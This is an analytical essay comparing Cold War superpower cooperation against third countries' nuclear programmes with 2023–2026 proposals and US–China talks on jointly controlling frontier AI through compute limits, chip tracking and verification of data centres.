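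| **Iran, 2006–26** | China, as a partner | Washington: sanctions and limits on enrichment | Joint sanctions and the 2015 deal; open dispute from 2025 | No bomb; a large uranium stockpile |

West Germany and South Korea are the clearest successes, and in both cases the country's own patron applied the decisive pressure. The superpowers never jointly attacked a third country's nuclear programme, and neither clearly agreed to let the other attack one.

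### Shared interest and working habits

Potter and Bidgood attribute Soviet–American cooperation to a shared interest that officials learned to act on. In War on the Rocks, they argue that leaders had to back cooperation and bodies such as the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had to argue for it inside government, and that it helped when the same diplomats kept meeting. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, worked on the NPT in the 1960s, on export controls in the 1970s and at the treaty's 1985 review conference. He and his American counterpart George Bunn agreed on the scope of IAEA inspections while hiking by Lake Geneva.

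The two governments even cooperated on weapons that neither had deployed. The United States proposed a ban on radiological weapons, which scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, to head off a broader Soviet resolution that American officials feared would cover "virtually anything (including the jaw-bone of an ass)". Experts from both sides spent two years on a joint draft and then defended it against changes proposed by other governments. The draft never became a treaty, but Potter and Bidgood think the contact helped other negotiations.

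Their account fits the order of events. Khrushchev rebuffed Harriman in 1963, Gromyko agreed to draft a treaty with Rusk in 1966, and Brezhnev volunteered intelligence in 1977. The account explains less well why the superpowers cooperated against some countries' programmes and not others. Washington and Moscow were consulting regularly while each was shielding a client. Washington and Beijing, by contrast, repeatedly agreed on sanctions against North Korea without any such consultations.

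McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, looks for more specific conditions by comparing one success, the Soviet–American settlement over NATO's nuclear sharing, with two failures. The failures are Eisenhower's 1955 "Open Skies" offer of mutual overflights, which Moscow rejected after two weeks, and the 1958 nuclear test moratorium, which collapsed after nearly three years. McDonnell finds that cooperation is more likely to last when neither side expects the other to gain an advantage from it, when leaders think years ahead, and when cheating is hard to hide.

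Relative advantage explains better than shared interest why the United States did not support a Soviet strike on China's nuclear arsenal in 1969. The strike would have destroyed an arsenal that Washington also disliked, but Nixon's advisers expected it to leave the Soviet Union stronger in Asia. The NPT, by contrast, left the balance of power in Europe largely unchanged.

### Collusion at other states' expense

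The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman published a formal model of superpower behaviour in 2015, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*. Other scholars had described the NPT either as a cartel, which the nuclear powers imposed on everyone else, or as a "grand bargain", in which other states gave up the bomb in return for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. Coe and Vaynman argue that neither would have worked alone. The reviews in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) set out the main assumptions:

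- Most states prefer a world with few nuclear powers to one with many, and will go without the bomb if they expect their neighbours to do the same.
- A few "spoilers" want the bomb anyway, and only coercion will stop them.
- Coercion is expensive, so the superpowers can afford it only if there are few spoilers.
- Each superpower fears that the other will take advantage of its restraint, so they have to act together.

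Coe and Vaynman call this collusion because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on other states. They predict that both superpowers will oppose states that refuse to join the treaty or break it, and that neither will help a state get the bomb. In their account of the timing, each superpower saw advantages in letting certain clients have nuclear weapons until well into the 1960s. France and China then became harder to manage as allies, and both superpowers grew more willing to take on the burden of enforcement. Coe and Vaynman found support for their model in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that stayed out of the NPT or violated it. They concluded that the treaty system had substantially reduced the spread of the bomb, which earlier studies had not found.

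The model fits West Germany and South Korea well, since the United States restrained its own allies while the Soviet Union backed the common rules. It fits Israel, India and Pakistan badly, because patrons protected their programmes. The treaty system survived these three cases, so they do not refute the model, but the model does not by itself explain why patrons enforced the rules in South Korea and not in Pakistan.

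The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers, disputes the explanation of the timing. He thinks the superpowers changed course because each could now destroy the other and both wanted to stabilise Europe. He writes that Moscow's main concern was Germany all along. He quotes Szalontai's study of India, in which a Soviet diplomat at the UN said that the NPT was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would not cause serious international tension. Soviet behaviour in the 1960s supports Nuti on Germany. Dobrynin answered Bundy's question about China by complaining about the MLF, and Moscow accepted the treaty once the MLF was gone. But mutual vulnerability cannot explain the differences between later cases, since it was just as real in 1977, when Carter confronted South Africa, as in 1979, when he avoided accusing Israel of a test.

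Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, also sees the superpowers as partners defending their joint dominance. He argues that they used arms control to contain challenges to it because they feared that such challenges could lead to war between them. The treaty talks fit this view, but Nixon's response to the Soviet–Chinese crisis of 1969 does not, because he moved towards China, the main challenger to that dominance.

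### A worked example

A small invented example, much simpler than Coe and Vaynman's model, shows how the same patron can refuse to act alone, agree to act with its rival, and refuse again when the client matters more to it.

Suppose that a third country is trying to build a bomb, and that its success would cost each of two rivals 10 units. It has a 0.8 chance of success if nobody presses it, 0.7 if one rival does and 0.4 if both do. Pressing costs the patron 2, because it angers a client, and costs the other rival 0.5. Each rival's expected cost is the chance of success times 10, plus whatever it spends on pressing:

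| | Patron's expected cost | Other rival's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither presses** | 8 | 8 |
| **Only the patron presses** | 7 + 2 = 9 | 7 |
| **Only the other rival presses** | 7 | 7 + 0.5 = 7.5 |
| **Both press** | 4 + 2 = 6 | 4 + 0.5 = 4.5 |

The patron will not press alone, because doing so lowers the expected harm by 1 but loses it 2. The other rival gains 1 by pressing alone and loses only 0.5, so it will press whatever the patron does. Once the other rival is pressing, the patron joins, because joining lowers the expected harm from 7 to 4, a gain of 3 against a loss of 2.

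Now suppose the client becomes vital and pressing it costs the patron 8. Joining still gains only 3, so the patron refuses. In general, a patron joins when

(*p*₁ − *p*₂) × *H* > *c*

where *p*₁ is the chance of success if only the other rival presses, *p*₂ the chance if both do, *H* the harm to the patron and *c* its cost of pressing.

Compensation can sometimes make a deal possible. If the patron gives up 5 by pressing and gains 3 in return, joining leaves it 2 worse off. The other rival also gains 3 from the patron's help, so it could offer the patron 2.5 to take part. Kissinger's proposed supercomputer sale to France in 1976 followed a similar logic. If the patron had to give up 8, no compensation would work, because its help is worth only 6 to the two rivals combined.

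How much a patron stands to lose by pressing a client depends on more than the client's importance. West Germany was probably America's most important ally in Europe, but the United States could press it at fairly little risk because it depended on American protection. Pakistan was generally a less important ally, but within a few weeks of the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States had much more to lose by pressing it.

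The patron's decision also depends on how much a new bomb would harm it. If the harm is only 5, joining brings a benefit of 1.5, which is less than the 2 the patron would have to give up. If Khrushchev meant even part of what he told Harriman about a Chinese bomb, he had little reason to sacrifice anything to stop it.

Trust matters only under some conditions. It doesn't matter in the original example, because the other rival always presses and the patron knows this. But if each rival loses 2 by pressing, neither will press alone, although each would join the other. Whether both act or both wait then depends on what each believes the other will do. Regular meetings like those Potter and Bidgood describe could help here, but they could do little about a loss of 8.

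### Who loses most from a new bomb

Real rivals seldom suffer equal harm, unlike the two in the example. In Gavin's account, Washington wanted to protect its own freedom of action and went to "extraordinary lengths" to stop the spread of the bomb. He regards this as a separate strategy from containing communism. Cooperation with Moscow was only one part of that strategy. Bell (2023) lists it alongside pressure on allies such as Sweden and Taiwan, sanctions, and bargains that kept existing arsenals hidden.

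Gavin's argument helps explain why Washington made so many of the requests and applied so much of the pressure listed in the table. Nuti thinks it overstates the continuity of American policy, and the case of Pakistan supports him. Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but "will now set that aside for the time being". The political scientists Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller answer that Washington kept pursuing non-proliferation in such cases by asking its friends not to test or reveal their weapons. That was a real limit, but far less than Washington had wanted, and it settled for this because it had more urgent business. Gavin's theory also covers only American policy, so it cannot explain why Moscow or Beijing agreed or refused to cooperate.

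Kroenig (2009) argues in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism* that when a country gets nuclear weapons, the states harmed most are those that could otherwise send their armed forces against it. A weaker power loses less, and may even benefit if the weapons constrain a stronger rival. The theory applies to any power. In a separate test on great-power policy from 1945 to 2000, Kroenig compared this power-projection theory with the simpler idea that states oppose nuclear weapons for enemies and tolerate them for friends. He found some support for both, but the power-projection theory performed significantly better.

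The table partly supports him. Washington raised programmes in many parts of the world, as one would expect of a country with forces almost everywhere. Moscow worried most about West Germany and, by 1969, China, both within reach of the Soviet army. South Africa is harder to explain this way because Moscow had far less military reach there, but raising the alarm had little downside for Moscow and embarrassed the West.

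Soviet aid to China in the 1950s is a bigger problem for Kroenig's theory. According to the Cato Institute's summary, Kroenig expects states to avoid giving nuclear help to weaker countries they could dominate, but to be more willing when they share an enemy with the recipient. The Soviet Union was far stronger than China and shared a long border with it, but both countries opposed the United States, so the two expectations conflict. Khrushchev helped China partly to repay Mao for supporting him in Soviet domestic politics, a motive that neither expectation covers.

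Kroenig's theory also does not easily explain the American response in 1969 to a possible Soviet attack on China's nuclear plants. American forces operated all around China, so the theory implies that Washington should have welcomed the plants' destruction. Hyland did see the appeal, but Nixon and Kissinger cared more about what the Soviet Union would gain.

### More great powers, fiercer rivalry

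Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that when many companies and governments compete to sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against one another to get looser conditions. Great powers, which she calls "thwarters", try to stop this. She argues that they succeed most often when there is only one great power and least often when there are several. When there is more than one, fiercer rivalry between them makes success less likely.

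The founding of the London suppliers' group supports part of Gheorghe's argument, because Moscow and Washington were on fairly good terms when they set it up, and France and West Germany were competing hard for customers. Her historical count is weaker evidence. She counts seven states that acquired the bomb between 1945 and 1974, two between 1975 and 1990, and one between 1991 and 2014. But the seven include the United States and the Soviet Union. Excluding them, a new nuclear power appeared about every six years in the first period and every eight in the second, which is a small difference. Several of the countries most able to build a bomb had also done so by 1974.

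Her prediction for a world of several great powers looks more accurate. North Korea now has Russia as a second protector, and China has less reason to please Washington than it had in 2006. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the whole non-proliferation system. Even so, fierce rivalry did not stop the Soviet Union and the United States from consulting each other in the early 1980s.

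### Rules that make pressure cheaper

The NPT may also have changed what governments regarded as normal, though probably not through its material rewards. Vaynman's review of new historical research in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues' *Forum, No. 8* (2015) discusses Dane Swango's finding that the promise of civilian nuclear technology gave states little incentive to join the treaty. The countries that most worried Washington already had the technology, and the United States was willing to help countries outside the treaty too. Vaynman concludes that the bargains behind the NPT were more coercive than the usual account suggests.

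A treaty can still make coercion easier, as the NPT did for China over North Korea. In the worked example, a treaty would do this by lowering the patron's cost, and a reduction from 4 to 2 would turn a refusal into an agreement.

China's history shows how much a state's position can change. In September 1975 a Chinese vice-premier, Ji Dengkui, citing Kissinger, told a Romanian visitor that treaties were pieces of paper that could be torn up at any time. Three decades later China was voting for sanctions on North Korea and Iran. Among the countries shielded by patrons, Israel, India and Pakistan had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so their patrons had no broken promise to excuse.

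The link between membership and pressure is hard to interpret, however, since a country may stay out of the treaty because it expects its patron to protect it. Rules were also not always necessary for rivals to act together, as the superpowers did over South Africa in 1977, when it was outside the NPT. And rules did not keep China and the United States together on Iran, an NPT member, once they disagreed about who had broken the 2015 agreement.

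My reading of the cases would put the cost to the patron first, with rules and habits as things that can reduce it.

### Few cases and closed archives

Eleven cases are too few to separate this many explanations. South Africa had no patron, and its bomb would have embarrassed the West and alarmed Africa. Moscow and Washington had also been working together on export rules for three years. Any of these facts could explain why they acted, and no other case differs from South Africa's in only one respect. The cases also influenced one another. Soviet officials learned from their experience with China before they dealt with India, and Pakistan's leaders watched how Washington treated Israel.

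The evidence about motives comes mostly from American files. Vaynman found it curious that the new historical research covered the Soviet Union so little, and noted that Soviet records are much harder to access. Historians therefore have to infer why Khrushchev refused in 1963 and why Davydov asked his question in 1969. For China's decisions on North Korea and Iran, outsiders have votes, trade figures and official statements, but hardly any internal papers. With so little internal evidence, it is easy to explain a patron's decision after the event by picking whichever loss to the patron fits it.

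Scholars have also tended to study successful cooperation. The seven case studies in Bidgood and Potter's 2021 volume describe occasions when the United States and Russia found common ground. Such cases can show how officials reached agreement, but not whether the same conditions were present when officials failed to agree. McDonnell deliberately included failures, though all three of his cases date from 1955 to 1966.

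A government that expected both superpowers to oppose a bomb programme might never have started one, leaving no crisis for historians to study. Coe and Vaynman's theory implies that there were many such governments, but the table includes none of them.

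## AI proposals and US–China talks, 2023–2026

Since 2023, researchers have proposed that the United States and China jointly control frontier AI, the most capable general AI models of the day. Their proposals borrow heavily from the NPT and nuclear export controls. The two governments have held talks on AI over the same period but have mostly discussed shared risks, and none of the commitments reported so far concerns another country's AI programme.

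The proposals rely on controlling compute, the chips and computing time used to train and run AI models, because governments can count and track chips, while algorithms are only information. An early draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), took principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Two proposals from 2025 develop the nuclear comparison in much more detail but disagree about whom to stop.

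### Keeping AI from "rogue actors"

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that governments should guard advanced AI chips as they guard enriched uranium. They want to keep dangerous AI from "rogue actors", by which they mean "terrorist groups and small pariah states". They fear that these actors could use it to make biological weapons or attack power grids and other infrastructure.

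Under their plan, anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence that identified the chips, the buyer and any intended transfer. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to help check that chips were where their owners had declared them, and would verify the disposal of old ones. Chips could also carry software that would locate them to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring signal delays from several landmarks. The software would disable any chip that had crossed a forbidden border.

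Trained models need separate protection, because nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, once they are published. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest an international ban on releasing open-weight models that match an expert virologist's abilities. They want companies to secure unpublished weights against terrorists and ideologically motivated employees, but not against a superpower's intelligence services. They argue that security against a superpower could take years to reach and would drive away the many Chinese researchers at American AI companies.

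*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects China to cooperate out of self-interest. It notes that Washington worked with both Moscow and Beijing on nuclear, chemical and biological arms to protect itself, and helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse. The paper suggests that if the United States began to treat its AI chips like fissile material, it might persuade China to do the same.

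This would require much less of Beijing than Harriman asked of Khrushchev in 1963, since China would mainly be looking after its own chips. But Beijing would have to help enforce a system of chip controls that Washington aims partly at China. That makes the comparison with nuclear exports awkward, because the London suppliers' rules, which Moscow helped to write, were aimed at other countries. Hendrycks and colleagues' own example of smuggling is a company in Singapore that buys chips legally and sends them on to China.

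*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, relies on threats to restrain rival powers, an arrangement it calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". A state that tried to dominate the others through AI, or risked losing control of it, could expect them to sabotage its project. They might start with spying and covert tampering, move on to cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and in the worst case bomb data centres. The paper cites American interest in crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s as evidence that leaders contemplate such measures. But the United States never attacked, so the case also shows that a government can consider a preventive strike at length and then accept the new capability.

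The threat of sabotage could apply to a middle power such as France or South Korea if its AI project alarmed others, but the controls on "rogue actors" would not.

### A council of two

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, call for a worldwide halt to progress towards superintelligence in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere.

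The draft limits training by the number of floating-point operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is strict, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. The draft also requires owners of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025), or their equivalent, to keep them in monitored facilities.

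The number of chips follows from the limits on training. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small unmonitored cluster could therefore break the monitoring rule fairly easily but could not practically train a banned model.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits. The MIRI researchers use one estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, too few to require monitoring. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training methods and better AI chips.

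Under the MIRI draft, an Executive Council would run the agreement, and its only initial members would be the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and each member could veto the technical staff's decisions. Other countries could recommend amendments, but only the council could adopt them. Washington and Moscow never had that much power over the NPT. But the draft would also put American and Chinese data centres under inspection, while the NPT requires no inspections in the nuclear powers.

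Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to countries outside the agreement, though those countries could still rent monitored computing in member countries. The rule resembles the full-scope safeguards that Canada wanted for nuclear exports in the 1970s. The draft also encourages, but does not require, members to help one another detect dangerous AI work in non-member countries.

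The most drastic article would let a member take "Protective Actions", including force, if credible evidence showed that a state or any other group was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits. This would apply whether or not the target had joined. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council would normally come first. After that, the member could sabotage the project, seize chips or attack the hardware. It would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop once the threat had ended. The other members would promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or retaliate against it.

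That promise would mean accepting the use of force, which neither superpower clearly did in the nuclear cases. It would also be made in writing before anyone knew the target. A member could attack without the council's permission. The council would review the attack afterwards, but it acts by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. These show that governments will use force against a nuclear programme, but they are poor precedents for a rival consenting to it, since there is no sign that China consented.

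Leaving the agreement proposed by the MIRI researchers would be harder than leaving the NPT. A country would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and the remaining members could still attack it if it later tried to build superintelligence. The researchers had North Korea's exit from the NPT in mind.

The two proposals thus give Beijing very different roles:

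| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Terrorists and criminals** | The main target of controls on chips and models | Covered, along with any other non-state group |
| **Other states** | Controls on small pariah states; threats of sabotage between rival powers | Limits on all members; chip embargo on non-members |
| **China's role** | Guards its own chips and may join a ban on some open-weight models | Governs the agreement with the United States |
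| **Use of force** | A threat that deters rival powers | A last resort against any state or group |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Official talks began on a much smaller scale. President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

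The two governments wanted different things from the talks. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the dialogue as a way to manage security risks. The Chinese side included science, planning and internet agencies in supporting roles. Beijing seemed to value the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had valued climate talks.

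On 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi affirmed in Lima, Peru, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement included no means of checking compliance and no demands on other nuclear powers.

### Three summits in 2026

President Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026. China's foreign ministry then announced that they had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the two leading AI powers had to work together to develop and regulate the technology, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. The White House had not yet confirmed the dialogue, though Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed AI.

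Before the talks began, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the global South, at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Asia Times reported. The partnerships show that China wants to win over many third countries as partners, which could make it reluctant to restrict their access to AI. Chinese commentators said Washington wanted to talk because it feared that China was winning the AI race, but that explanation flatters Beijing, and the May agreement came before the conference.

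Chen (2026), in *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the first official talks devoted solely to AI since Trump's return to office. The weekend before Xi's visit to Washington, Bessent worked on a channel for reporting AI incidents. Trump seemed to want little more. On 24 September, the day the leaders met, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Xi's public position was different. At the meeting, he urged safeguards that would keep AI "under human control" (The Business Times, *‘Under human control’*, 2026).

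The White House published the results late the next day. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists the main ones for AI:

- The two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next meeting by November.
- They would set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents".
- They would refer to AI as "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term.

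Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far surpasses humans, but the White House now uses it for AI in general. A dialogue on "SI" is therefore not necessarily about the systems that the MIRI draft would ban.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel and agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. On the scale of cooperation used for the nuclear cases, the channel is closest to sharing intelligence. It lets each government warn the other about serious incidents, but its reported terms do not mention third countries, whereas Brezhnev's 1977 message concerned one.

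In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge. "Shared risks" could include terrorists' use of AI, but he mentioned neither terrorists nor other countries' programmes in the reported remarks.

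Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". He said the same day that he would not allow strong rules to control or suppress the technology. Three days earlier, his government had further restricted Chinese access to advanced American AI chips.

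Bessent described a more definite result the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But an interview is weak evidence of an agreement's terms, and "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a system in advance.

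The AI commitments reported from Shenzhen named no third country, though Trump spoke there about Iran's nuclear programme. Trump and Xi are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### The debate over a deal

Scher and his co-authors argue for a far-reaching deal mainly because they think the risk is intolerable. They say even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They also think delay would make a halt harder to enforce, because chips would spread, algorithms would improve and governments might build secret data centres. They admit that a deal would end the United States' lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and had too little political support in either country when they wrote.

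*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book behind MIRI's proposal, argues that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that even a reader who accepts this would still need reasons to believe that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. The book argues these two points "far less fully". The MIRI draft partly supports the second by describing how hardware is spreading and computing needs are falling. On the first, it mostly assumes that frightened leaders would cooperate. In 1963, however, Kennedy's fear of a Chinese bomb did not persuade Khrushchev to cooperate against China's nuclear programme.

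Others want the two governments to start with technical exchanges of the kind Bessent described. Each side could compare testing methods or report an accident without giving up its lead or trusting the other's promises. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a former State Department adviser on China, described the aim as "coordination, not cooperation". Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) are more hopeful about the long term and call the prospects for cooperation on AI "promising".

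Even a modest exchange needs officials who can carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both countries need agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise further steps. It warns that without them, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The Cold War record supports this warning because Soviet–American cooperation relied on officials who kept meeting for years.

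Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because it would hurt American companies, according to KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*. This is an argument against limits on American developers. It has less force against an incident channel, which he accepted, or against rules that would apply mainly to terrorists.

The risk of cheating is a more serious objection to a halt. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who favour cooperation against terrorists, reject a voluntary moratorium between the great powers. They argue that armed forces want exactly the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that without verification each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. Each country already sees the other as the problem, according to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026).

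The MIRI researchers reply that large AI projects are hard to hide. They think intelligence agencies could easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips and could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure whether agencies could find one with 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Monitoring devices built into the chips might help, but secure versions could take two to five years to develop.

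Their inspection rules would let China and the United States each veto a search on its own territory. Inspectors would monitor declared data centres continuously, but could visit a suspected secret site only if the council agreed unanimously. Each country could still watch the other with satellites, spies and informants, and using the veto would itself look suspicious. But a government that expected the other to cheat would have little reason to accept such a rule.

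## Could Washington and Beijing stop a third country's frontier AI programme?

The United States could probably keep most countries from building a frontier AI programme without China's help, because American companies sell most of the chips and own most of the computing power, but it could not keep those countries from using Chinese models. Joint action would mean Washington withheld hardware and Beijing agreed not to make up for the loss. Whether both governments would want this depends on which country was building the AI and whose partner it was.

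### The candidates

Few countries besides the United States and China have much AI computing of their own. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, leaving 18 per cent for everyone else. Britain, Germany and Japan used to be strong in supercomputing, but *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that they now play only marginal roles in AI. The gap is wider still in training, where the United States and China have nearly all the computing behind frontier models, according to a chart by Dror Poleg that uses Epoch's data up to August 2026.

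Other countries' share of the world's AI compute may stay small even as the amount they own grows enormously. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that in 2031 Europe will own about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute, and all countries outside Europe, China and the United States about 11 per cent. Europe's 5 per cent would use 21 gigawatts of power. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* puts the power needed by all the world's AI chips in January 2026 at a little over 10 gigawatts.

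The Gulf states have the largest plans. Voronoi, a website for data graphics, lists more than 23 million H100-equivalents (computing power measured against Nvidia's H100 chip) for the United Arab Emirates (UAE), over 7 million for Saudi Arabia, 5.1 million for South Korea and 1.2 million for India. These figures make more sense as a rough ranking of ambitions. They cannot be counts of working chips, since *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million.

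| Country | Patron or main partner | Position in AI |
|---|---|---|
| **France, United Kingdom** | United States, through NATO | Little computing in 2025; the French company Mistral trains its own models |
| **Japan, South Korea** | United States, by defence treaty | Japan had little computing in 2025; South Korea plans very large sites |
| **UAE, Saudi Arabia** | United States for chips and arms; both also trade heavily with China | The largest plans outside the two leading powers |
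| **India** | None; it buys American chips and Russian arms, and is a rival of China | Many engineers, modest computing |
| **Russia** | China, as a partner | Western sanctions restrict its supply of chips |

Most of these countries rely on the United States for protection, chips or both, so Washington would be restraining its own partners, as it did with West Germany in the 1960s. South Africa, by contrast, had no patron in 1977. West Germany gave up a share in NATO's missiles and received a seat on a planning committee. A similar bargain for AI might offer a country guaranteed access to American models, and a say in how the leading powers test them, in exchange for not training its own.

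Washington has already seen one small bargain of this kind succeed. The Emirati company G42 agreed to drop Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. But that deal moved G42 away from China and towards American AI, so Beijing had no reason to welcome it.

France and Britain would be harder to restrain than West Germany was, because they have nuclear weapons and so depend less on American protection. India and Russia also have nuclear weapons, which all but rules out a preventive strike on half the countries in the table.

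### What outsiders would see of a one-gigawatt site

A large AI site becomes visible long before anyone trains a model there. Its owner has to order chips from a handful of makers, apply for permits and a grid connection, and install cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes these "massive chillers" as hard to hide. Epoch's analysts learn of new sites from company announcements, news reports and social media, then estimate each site's size from satellite images and permits.

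One of their estimates, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, gives a ratio for working out how many chips a one-gigawatt site would hold. Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has about 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 megawatts of IT power, which is the electricity for the computers without the cooling:

199,000 ÷ 237 ≈ 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt

A site with one gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) of IT power would therefore have about 840,000. At Omaha's prices it would cost about $38 billion.

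Two other figures suggest this is the right order of magnitude. An H100 draws 700 watts, as Scher and colleagues note, so a gigawatt could run at most 1.4 million of them even if the other equipment used no electricity. The world total that The Decoder reported works out to just under 1.5 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt. Newer chips do more computation per watt, and Epoch expects Omaha itself to reach about 2.3 million per gigawatt in 2028. So 840,000 is a low estimate for a site with the latest chips.

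Such a data centre would be hard to miss. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, which is roughly this size, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle and cover more land than 450 football pitches, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*.

Much smaller sites could still train powerful models. The next table shows how long a site would need to perform 10²⁶ operations, which South Korea's AI law uses as a rough marker for the most powerful models. The table assumes that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half an H100's maximum speed.

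| H100-equivalents | IT power | Time to 10²⁶ operations | Would outsiders find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **840,000** | 1,000 MW | 33 hours | Almost certainly |
| **10,000** | 12 MW | Nearly 4 months | Probably |
| **1,000** | 1.2 MW | About 3 years | Doubtful |

*How to Catch a GPU* judges sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents "still mostly detectable", mainly by satellite. But an analyst would have to recognise such a site among many similar ones. The paper cites a 2023 estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Epoch has identified sites housing just 15 per cent of the world's frontier chips, though it looks mainly for very large sites and uses public sources. Governments also have spies, better satellites and the power to demand company records.

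*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Infrared images can help show that a data centre is running, because its temperature stays within a narrow range all day, but they cannot show whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. American analysts had a similar problem in 1964, when they misread what the Chinese plant at Baotou made despite having good photographs of it.

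Sales records would be the best way to find sites that satellites miss. Scher and colleagues propose that inspectors check samples of chipmakers' and distributors' sales from the past few years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) extends this to suppliers of other specialised components, but says inspectors would struggle to find an underwater or otherwise hidden site with strong security.

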